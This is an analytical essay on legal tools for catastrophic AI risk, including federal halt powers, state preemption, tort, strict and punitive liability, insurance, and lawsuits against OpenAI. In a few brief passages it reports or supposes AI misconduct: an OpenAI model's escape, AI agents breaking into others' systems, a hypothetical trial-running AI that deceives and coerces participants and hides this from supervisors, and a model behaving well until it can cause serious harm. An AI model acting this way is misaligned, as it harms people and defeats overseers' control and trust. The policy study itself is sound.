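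Anthropic wants judges to act quickly in an emergency, so the delay might be short. The greater difficulty is that the government would need convincing evidence when it knew least. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because a mistaken provisional order costs a company a few weeks of sales, but failing to issue one that was needed could lead to deaths. However, the Act would let a hostile Secretary do real damage to a company in 45 days. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

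AEGIS is also narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, including the use of AI to speed up AI development, which the draft leaves out. Cimino said some of the company's ideas about slowing development were too new to turn into policy language.

### Other proposals for stopping a model

A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and nobody could release one without taking part in the programme. But a company that took part could release its model even if the results were alarming. The bill's main value would be what the government learned from the tests. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

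The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is more direct. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system that might cause catastrophic harm. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says companies would also have to build the technical means to do this. That requirement would be useful whichever department gave the order, because an order to halt a model achieves little if its developer can't switch it off.

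Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of some unsafe models and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

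OpenAI has proposed a federal system in which an outside evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's June framework, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. The paper compares Anthropic's framework to the testing that the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft.

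### What officials would have to do

The FRONTIER Act imposes duties on the government. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "shall" issue rules within 180 days on safety frameworks and on licensing verifiers, and "shall" review every incident report a developer submits. These duties are specific, and the rulemaking has a deadline, so a claimant with standing could probably ask a court to enforce the duties.

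But the bill uses "may" rather than "shall" for the power to halt. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk "shall" refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary "may" then order a halt. Once the danger has passed, the Secretary "shall" lift the order. A company could therefore sue to end a halt that had lasted too long, but someone who thought a model should have been halted would have no duty to enforce against the Secretary.

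This imbalance has a reasonable justification. If finding an imminent risk compelled the Secretary to halt a model, a Secretary who didn't want to halt it could avoid making the finding. Congress could instead require a written decision, with reasons, within a few days of every referral. The Secretary could still say no, but could not ignore a verifier's warning. A court could order the Secretary to issue an overdue decision without judging the model itself.

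One provision might even discourage officials from publishing methods for assessing these risks. If the Secretary has published methods, the department must apply them in a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but it can skip that step if there are none. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring the department to publish its methods by a fixed date.

AEGIS would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to ask a judge for an order. The Kill Switch Act would likewise give Homeland Security a power it need not use, and California's attorney general may decide whether to sue over a violation. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill partly avoids relying on officials to act, because its ban on release would take effect automatically. A company that refused to be tested would be breaking the law even if the Energy Secretary did nothing, though someone would still have to collect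 the fines.

### Harm to political institutions

The definition in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so it mostly excludes damage to political institutions. A model might help someone rig a national election without causing any of these harms, and the definition's list of crimes includes theft and extortion but not election fraud. An attack on a government's computers would count if the repairs cost more than $1 billion, regardless of how long the government was unable to work.

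The single-incident requirement also excludes gradual harm. A company that became powerful enough to rival the state would probably do so over years, by selling useful products. No emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could address that, and the bill's registry would at most show who owned the company.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closer, because its list of adverse incidents includes significant erosion of civil liberties or economic competition. The EU AI Act covers the danger more fully. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and its preamble mentions democratic processes. The Commission's code of practice, which it offers developers as a way to comply, also requires them to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

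American lawmakers have some reason to exclude political harm from the grounds for halting a model. An official who could shut down a model because it threatened democracy could also shut down one that helped the opposition, and courts would closely scrutinize any order based on a model's output. Requiring developers to test for manipulation and publish the results would carry much less of that risk. The European approach gives officials more discretion, but only over models on the European market.

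### The fight over preemption

The states could try to fill these gaps, unless Congress prevents them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Dario Amodei had called such a ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

President Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an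 order cannot repeal them, but the threat of lawsuits and lost money can still influence legislators.

A White House letter was enough to stop a Utah bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told the senate's leader in February 2026 that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with one that depends mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

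Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that six Democratic senators introduced a bill in March to repeal the executive order. The administration continued its effort in July, when the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation impliedly overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

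In June, Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

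The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower set of subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" might let California argue that duties already in force survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside the three subjects. A simple ban on releasing catastrophically dangerous models, which California and New York both gave up, apparently falls outside them too. A state that passed such a ban would still have to persuade a court that it did not conflict with the Secretary's power to halt.

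The federal bill would be stronger than SB 53 in most respects. It would add audits, faster reporting, daily penalties and a power to halt, though the Secretary would not have to use that power. Some people who want strict regulation might accept the bill for these additions, but states would lose the ability to tighten their rules later, when models are more capable and Congress may be slow to act.

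Companies prefer a single standard because complying with many different laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what three or four similar laws on catastrophic risk cost a company with billions in revenue.

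Anthropic's draft would override state rules on much the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act. This is in some tension with the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Cimino said any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to clarify the states' role. He also said some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill that does not constrain regulation at either the state or federal level.

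The November 2026 elections weakened those members. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. Trahan also wants to broaden incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

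This version would let states try stricter rules, including their own audits. But companies would face different requirements in different states, so they would have less reason to support it. Courts would also have to decide when one law is more protective than another, which is easy when comparing reporting deadlines but hard when comparing different kinds of audit.

Passing the bill would still require Republican votes. The Democrats' 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and the party has a two-thirds majority in neither chamber, so it could not override a veto alone. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

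If Congress passes nothing, the state laws will stand unless the Justice Department successfully challenges them. California will keep its reporting rules, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the next Congress begins. There will still be no federal law designed to let the government halt frontier models.

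## Making developers pay for the harm they cause

Even without a new federal law, anyone injured by a frontier model can sue its developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. Some scholars think such claims should be the main restraint on developers. Because a developer knows more about its model than any official does, they would make it pay for any damage the model causes and let it decide how to prevent that damage.

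Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues on economic grounds that developers should pay for the harm they cause. A developer takes the profits from a new model, but other people bear most of the risk of a catastrophe. Governments tax some harms of this kind, such as carbon emissions. A carbon tax makes sense because a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks AI differs on both points, because nobody can say in advance how much risk a company adds by training a model, but a court can often identify who built a model once it has done harm.

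Support for making developers pay for the harm they cause grew after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, David Sacks and former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan have all endorsed the idea. They may well be right, but courts have hardly begun to consider such cases.

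### What a victim has to prove

Most tort claims depend on negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. Following industry custom is not a complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned this reasoning into a formula, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

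In practice, judges apply the formula narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, infers that they would not ask whether a company should have trained a model at all. A company that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got round the safeguards, even if its engineers had expected someone to. The tugboat case does not contradict this, because radios were already on sale. Negligence law pushes companies to adopt precautions that exist, but nobody has yet invented reliable precautions for very capable AI.

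Evidence is another obstacle, since the company holds the records of how it trained and tested its model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that courts should keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Under this proposal, if a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. Scarcella and Merken (2026) explain in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that California's Assembly Bill 316 stops developers from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

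Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. A terrorist who asked a model for help with a pathogen may also have used textbooks and another company's model. The victims' families would have to show that the first model's answers made the difference.

### Tigers, dynamite and frontier models

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, however good the cage was. American courts apply the same rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Many of them take the test from the Restatements, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes. Under the current version, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An older version, which many states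 still follow, lists six factors, including whether the activity's danger outweighs its value to the community.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI qualifies as ultrahazardous. Models are getting better at breaking into computers, and developers concede that their safeguards are imperfect, so some risk remains however careful they are. Training frontier models is also rare. Only a handful of companies do it, though more than a billion people may use AI.

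Both points have good answers. Porcaro calls OpenAI's July escape a perfect example, but he also says that the company tested the model with few safeguards and did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because reasonable care could have prevented the leak. As for common usage, the Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines and gas mains as common because they are everywhere, even though a single company may run them, and a judge could treat AI the same way.

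The doctrine also excludes some cases because it requires physical harm. Porcaro admits that it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. It would easily cover an epidemic, but not most of what AI agents did in 2026.

Misuse is probably the hardest problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, which seems wrong. The developer of a medical chatbot would likewise be liable if a plausible but mistaken diagnosis led to a patient's death, yet would earn little from the patients the chatbot saved. Companies would respond by making their models refuse useful questions.

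Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits with subsidies and still charge for the harm. In 1880 an English judge made a similar point about steam engines on the roads, saying that if the owner could not pay for the damage out of the profits, the machine did more harm than good. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular question, because the developer would still save money by refusing to answer whenever the answer might lead to a claim. This objection seems right for everyday uses, but it matters less for a rule that applies only to catastrophes, because few useful answers carry any real risk of causing one.

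So a judge would be unlikely to declare all frontier training abnormally dangerous, at least before a disaster. A judge would be more likely to classify a narrower activity this way, such as testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off. The classification could also be temporary. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* mentions that lawmakers applied strict liability to early aviation. Most American states dropped the rule as flying became safer.

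### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for the states in July 2026. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove carelessness they cannot see, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses.

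Section 3 of Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, defines the harm it covers as at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill adds up deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over twelve months, whereas California's SB 53 counts only single incidents. A hundred separate deaths from suicide or wrong diagnoses could therefore qualify, so Ramakrishnan's objection about medical chatbots applies to part of the bill. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

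Under Section 4, an AI model is not a legal person, and a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Section 5, the main rule, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers then divide the cost according to how much each contributed. A company that releases a model's weights is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those that modified versions cause. The section applies if the harm reaches the state or its residents, or if people in the state could use the model. The state could therefore claim that its law covers a disaster on another continent, but a court might well reject that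 claim.

Section 6 exempts everyone else from this form of liability, including businesses that build products on a frontier model, cloud providers, ordinary users and universities. They remain liable under other laws.

Under section 7, victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction or penalties, which are capped at $5 million per violation unless the harm is to infrastructure. Contracts cannot force victims into private arbitration or make a customer pay the developer's damages. Section 8 preserves existing claims and the powers of state agencies, and section 9 covers the starting date and what happens if a court strikes down part of the bill.

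The bill's drafting needs work. The clause on released weights refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. Section 7 gives the right to sue to a person "suffering catastrophic harm", although a harm such as a hundred deaths cannot be suffered by one person. A sympathetic judge could interpret the bill in a way that avoids both problems. More seriously, the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay. It removes victims' difficulty in proving fault, but they could still go without full compensation if the damages exceeded the developer's assets.

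### A catastrophe larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. If a safety measure that costs $3 billion a year would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year, so the company ought to adopt it.

Now suppose the company could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt. Its own expected loss is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year. Halving the chance saves it only $1 billion, so it declines the $3 billion measure. Strict liability makes no difference, because the company already expects to lose every lawsuit. Negligence law doesn't help either, because even though refusing the measure would be careless under Hand's formula, a court could still take at most $200 billion.

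The company in this example, Anthropic, is rich, but claimants could not collect a company's stock market value, much of which would vanish on the day its model caused a catastrophe. Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion when *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined developers' finances. By October 2026, investors expected it to be worth over $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

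### Extra damages for near misses

Weil proposes to charge for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. In one example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm. The company was lucky, because a system willing to deceive people might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. If a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Split among the hundred victims, that would give each an extra $20 million.

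These payments would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In the $1 trillion example, suppose smaller accidents happen with a 10% chance each year, and the same safety measure would halve that chance too. The measure is worth $5 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, a gap of $4 billion. The measure prevents a smaller accident in 5% of years, and $4 billion divided by 5% is $80 billion. If the company expects to pay $80 billion extra for each smaller accident, its interests match everyone else's:

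| Per year | Society | Company, ordinary damages only | Company, with $80 billion extra per smaller accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without the measure | $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected cost with the measure | $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Saving from the measure | $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

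The table leaves out ordinary compensation for the smaller accidents. An extra $40 billion would be just enough to make this measure worth buying, but a court cannot know what every precaution would cost, so it makes sense to close the whole gap.

The $2 billion in the clinical trial example is too low unless such an accident was almost certain. If the accident had only a 10% chance, the company would expect to pay for only a tenth of the risk it created. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, in which Weil works out the proposal, gives a formula that corrects for this. The formula multiplies the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages by the ratio of the victim's compensation to the total compensation the company could have expected to pay. In the $1 trillion example, the uncollectable part is 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion. Dividing by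 the 10% chance of an accident again gives $80 billion.

The formula also adjusts for how closely the two dangers are linked. If a precaution would halve the smaller accidents but reduce the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, the company should pay a smaller extra amount for those accidents. This is sensible because companies might otherwise spend their money preventing embarrassing failures while the worst risk stayed the same.

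Weil admits that the remedy depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. With ten smaller accidents for each catastrophe, as in the table, a company that can pay $200 billion can be made to take account of harm up to about $2 trillion. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would have to be $480 billion per accident, more than the company could pay. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage might cause a catastrophe without any smaller accidents first.

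### Whether courts would allow it

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to prove in most AI cases. State judges or legislatures could relax that requirement, but the constitutional limits on the size of awards are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The victims in Weil's clinical trial example would receive an award 200 times their compensation.

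That limit could defeat the scheme. If a smaller accident did $1 billion in harm and a court allowed nine times that in punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation, the safety measure would save the company only about $1.5 billion a year. The company would still refuse to spend $3 billion on it.

Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that the potential harm that counts is harm to the claimant. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit, so a court applying these decisions would almost certainly reduce an $80 billion award. A legislature might do better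 to impose a fine payable to the state. Such a fine would face a different constitutional test, though nobody has tried one of this size.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate earlier and with less information, since by the time of a trial a particular system has failed in a particular way. This is a fair point, but juries would lose some of that advantage because the formula counts only the risk that a reasonable person could have estimated when the company trained or released the model. They would have to set aside what the accident revealed about the odds.

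A company's own test results would be the obvious evidence against it. Ramakrishnan warns that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is alarming because everyone else relies on them to do both. Weil's formula partly guards against this by including what the company should have known. But if nobody ran a test, outsiders can't easily tell what it would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that someone other than the developer must check before release that the developer is looking for dangers properly. The audits and reporting duties in recent bills would provide some of that checking.

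Liability also doesn't cover some threats to public order. Weil concedes that no one could bring a tort claim over AI interference in an election, and the same is true of a company that grew too powerful by selling products that worked. A government that relied on lawsuits alone would struggle to satisfy *Öneryıldız*, which requires states to license and supervise dangerous activities before anyone dies.

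### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk every year instead of only after an accident. Weil wants the required coverage to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither buy a policy nor persuade investors to put up enough capital could not release the model. The insurer would also give a second opinion on the risk, which is useful if the founders are overconfident.

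Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could outweigh this effect by inspecting developers and setting premiums according to what they find. But Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, a tenth of what the company in the $1 trillion example could pay itself. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the catastrophes people fear from AI. Insurers are also adding exclusions for AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states.

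Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before it sold shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also said it might be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. This wording was public by late October 2026, and Athrappully reports that the nonprofits suing in San Francisco cite a 10 November filing for the same point. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the IPO filing also disclosed that insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

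Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, where Anthropic is a large customer. A law that required developers to insure fully against a $1 trillion disaster would in effect ban the model, because no insurer would sell the policy.

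Trout prefers to require cover only for catastrophes, which would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer together. A developer could not rely on an insurer that it alone owned. Above the commercial limit, the government could sell the cover and set the premium according to the risk. In the $1 trillion example, a fair premium for the uncollectable $800 billion would be $8 billion a year, or $4 billion with the safety measure in place. The saving would lead the company to adopt the measure, and no court would have to approve $80 billion in punitive damages. But officials would have to estimate the odds in advance and revise them for every new model, which supporters of liability hoped to avoid.

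### The nuclear bargain

The United States made a different bargain for nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought what insurance they could, the government promised a further $500 million, and the law capped liability at the sum of the two.

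Operators have since taken over most of the government's share. Each reactor now carries $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the pool to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the victims. The Supreme Court upheld the liability cap in 1978.

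Pooling would give each frontier AI developer a reason to watch the others, because it would have to help pay for their disasters. Developers would also understand each other's work better than most inspectors would. But the pool would have few members, and competitors might resist opening their laboratories to each other.

The cap is harder to defend because it weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. If the company in the $1 trillion example owed no more than $16 billion, the safety measure would save it $80 million a year instead of $1 billion. Weil objects that a cap suits a system for compensating victims but does little to prevent catastrophe. Regulators can make up for the weaker incentive with nuclear reactors because they know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Trout nevertheless favours limited liability for catastrophic accidents,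 combined with strict liability that falls only on the developer, because insurers can price a fixed obligation more easily.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers giving developers immunity from lawsuits in return for safeguards such as outside audits, or creating a fund that would pay victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. A fund would help someone who was harmed by an AI agent and couldn't afford years of litigation. Immunity seems the worse option for catastrophic risk, because the developer would have no financial reason to do more than the audit required.

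### Absolute liability in India

Indian law goes further than American strict liability. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas escaped from a Shriram factory in Delhi. The lawyer M.C. Mehta had already asked the Supreme Court of India to close the plant. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1986), the Court held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that the activity harms no one.

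Under the older English rule, a defendant could escape strict liability if a stranger or a natural disaster had caused the harm. The Indian judges allowed no such exceptions. They also held that compensation should increase with the size and wealth of the enterprise, so that larger companies have more reason to be careful.

Both parts would matter for AI. A developer could not blame the terrorist who misused its model or the spy who stole the weights. And a rule that ties damages to the defendant's wealth is closer to Weil's idea than anything in American law, though it still requires actual harm. But a claimant would have to persuade an Indian court that training or supplying a model is inherently dangerous in the way that storing toxic gas is. Collecting damages would also be difficult, because most frontier developers keep most of their assets outside India. In the Bhopal case, India sought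 more than $3 billion from the American company Union Carbide and settled for $470 million.

### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union has chosen a rule between negligence and full strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness.

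The directive makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If a defective product and a criminal both contributed to the harm, the criminal's role does not reduce the developer's liability. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the product's importer or the developer's representative in the EU.

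A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. This may be the most important exception for frontier AI, since developers often say that they do not fully understand their models. It would help a company less if the company's own tests had revealed the danger, which gives developers another reason not to test. The directive sets no cap on damages, but it doesn't require insurance or extra payments for near misses. A company facing a $1 trillion risk would therefore make the same calculation in Europe as in America.

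Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or loss of data that they never use for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from 2022, would have helped both companies and individuals prove fault in claims about AI, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. A hospital that lost its computer systems to a runaway agent would usually still have to prove fault under national law.

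## Asking courts to stop developers directly

People normally can't claim compensation until the harm has happened, but a judge can also order a defendant to stop. Some claimants think existing law already gives judges reason to stop frontier developers. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the four nonprofits suing in San Francisco. In a press release published by Orlando Advocate, he calls it "patently illegal" for companies to develop and release products they know are unsafe. If he is right, claimants don't have to wait for Congress to create a regulator or prove that a government must restrain AI companies.

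These claimants rely heavily on public nuisance. It began in medieval England as an offence against the Crown, such as blocking a road. American states have used it against polluters and, more recently, against the makers of lead paint and opioids. Its breadth lets claimants apply it to a new technology but also makes judges wary.

### Tam Hunt in Hawaii

Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025. He explained in Today Headline that he wanted the company to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had once endorsed, such as giving 20% of its resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

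Judge Jill Otake dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that September because Hunt lacked standing. A claimant in federal court who fears a future injury must show that it is "certainly impending", that it affects him personally, and that the order he wants would probably prevent it. Hunt alleged that jobs "could" disappear and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake found these harms too speculative, and no different for Hunt than for anyone else in the state. His expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.

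Otake also doubted that an order against OpenAI would help, since other companies could still offer similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court accepted that reducing part of a danger is worthwhile. Otake answered that Congress had authorised that kind of suit but not Hunt's. That distinction is valid, but it does not explain why removing a leading company would not reduce the risk. Her ruling that Hunt's injury was speculative is harder to fault, because he had described very little imminent harm to himself.

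Hunt did base one claim on a government's duty. He argued that OpenAI had violated the "public trust", the duty Hawaii's constitution places on the state to protect natural resources for the public. Otake barred him from raising the claim again, because the duty binds public bodies and he had sued only a private company. Anyone using the doctrine would have to sue the state and also connect AI to land, water or another natural resource.

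The judge let Hunt rewrite his other four claims. Hunt did so and again asked for an order against OpenAI. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), the company answered that possible future harms still did not count as an injury.

### Florida's request to stop new models

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. His complaint accuses them of unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. The nuisance count alleges that OpenAI's conduct "subverts the public order, decency, or morals", but most of the harms it describes, such as self-harm, eating disorders and addiction, are to ChatGPT users. The complaint mentions human extinction as a danger OpenAI knew about, but none of the orders it requests mentions training new models.

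Uthmeier added that request on 28 September, when he asked for a temporary injunction lasting until trial. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent outside safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The order would also keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida and bar OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to "tie them to the mast", and that Florida was answering the company's cry for help.

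A company's own statements can be used as evidence against it. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the motion quotes Altman's speech to the UN Security Council five days earlier, in which he agreed that companies should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people will keep it under control. Uthmeier invited OpenAI to accept the order voluntarily. If it did, a judge could punish the company for breaking that promise, which would otherwise risk only its reputation.

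It is less clear that the wrongs Florida alleges justify stopping new models. A judge normally has to fit an injunction to the violation. The judge can make OpenAI correct its advertising if it misled parents, or restrict children's access to ChatGPT if it harms them. To stop the company from training models, Florida would have to show that training is itself unlawful. Under the state's trade practices law, an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. People whose computers were attacked by an escaped AI agent could hardly have avoided the injury, but they may not be OpenAI's consumers. Nobody can say much, either, about the benefits of a model that does not exist yet.

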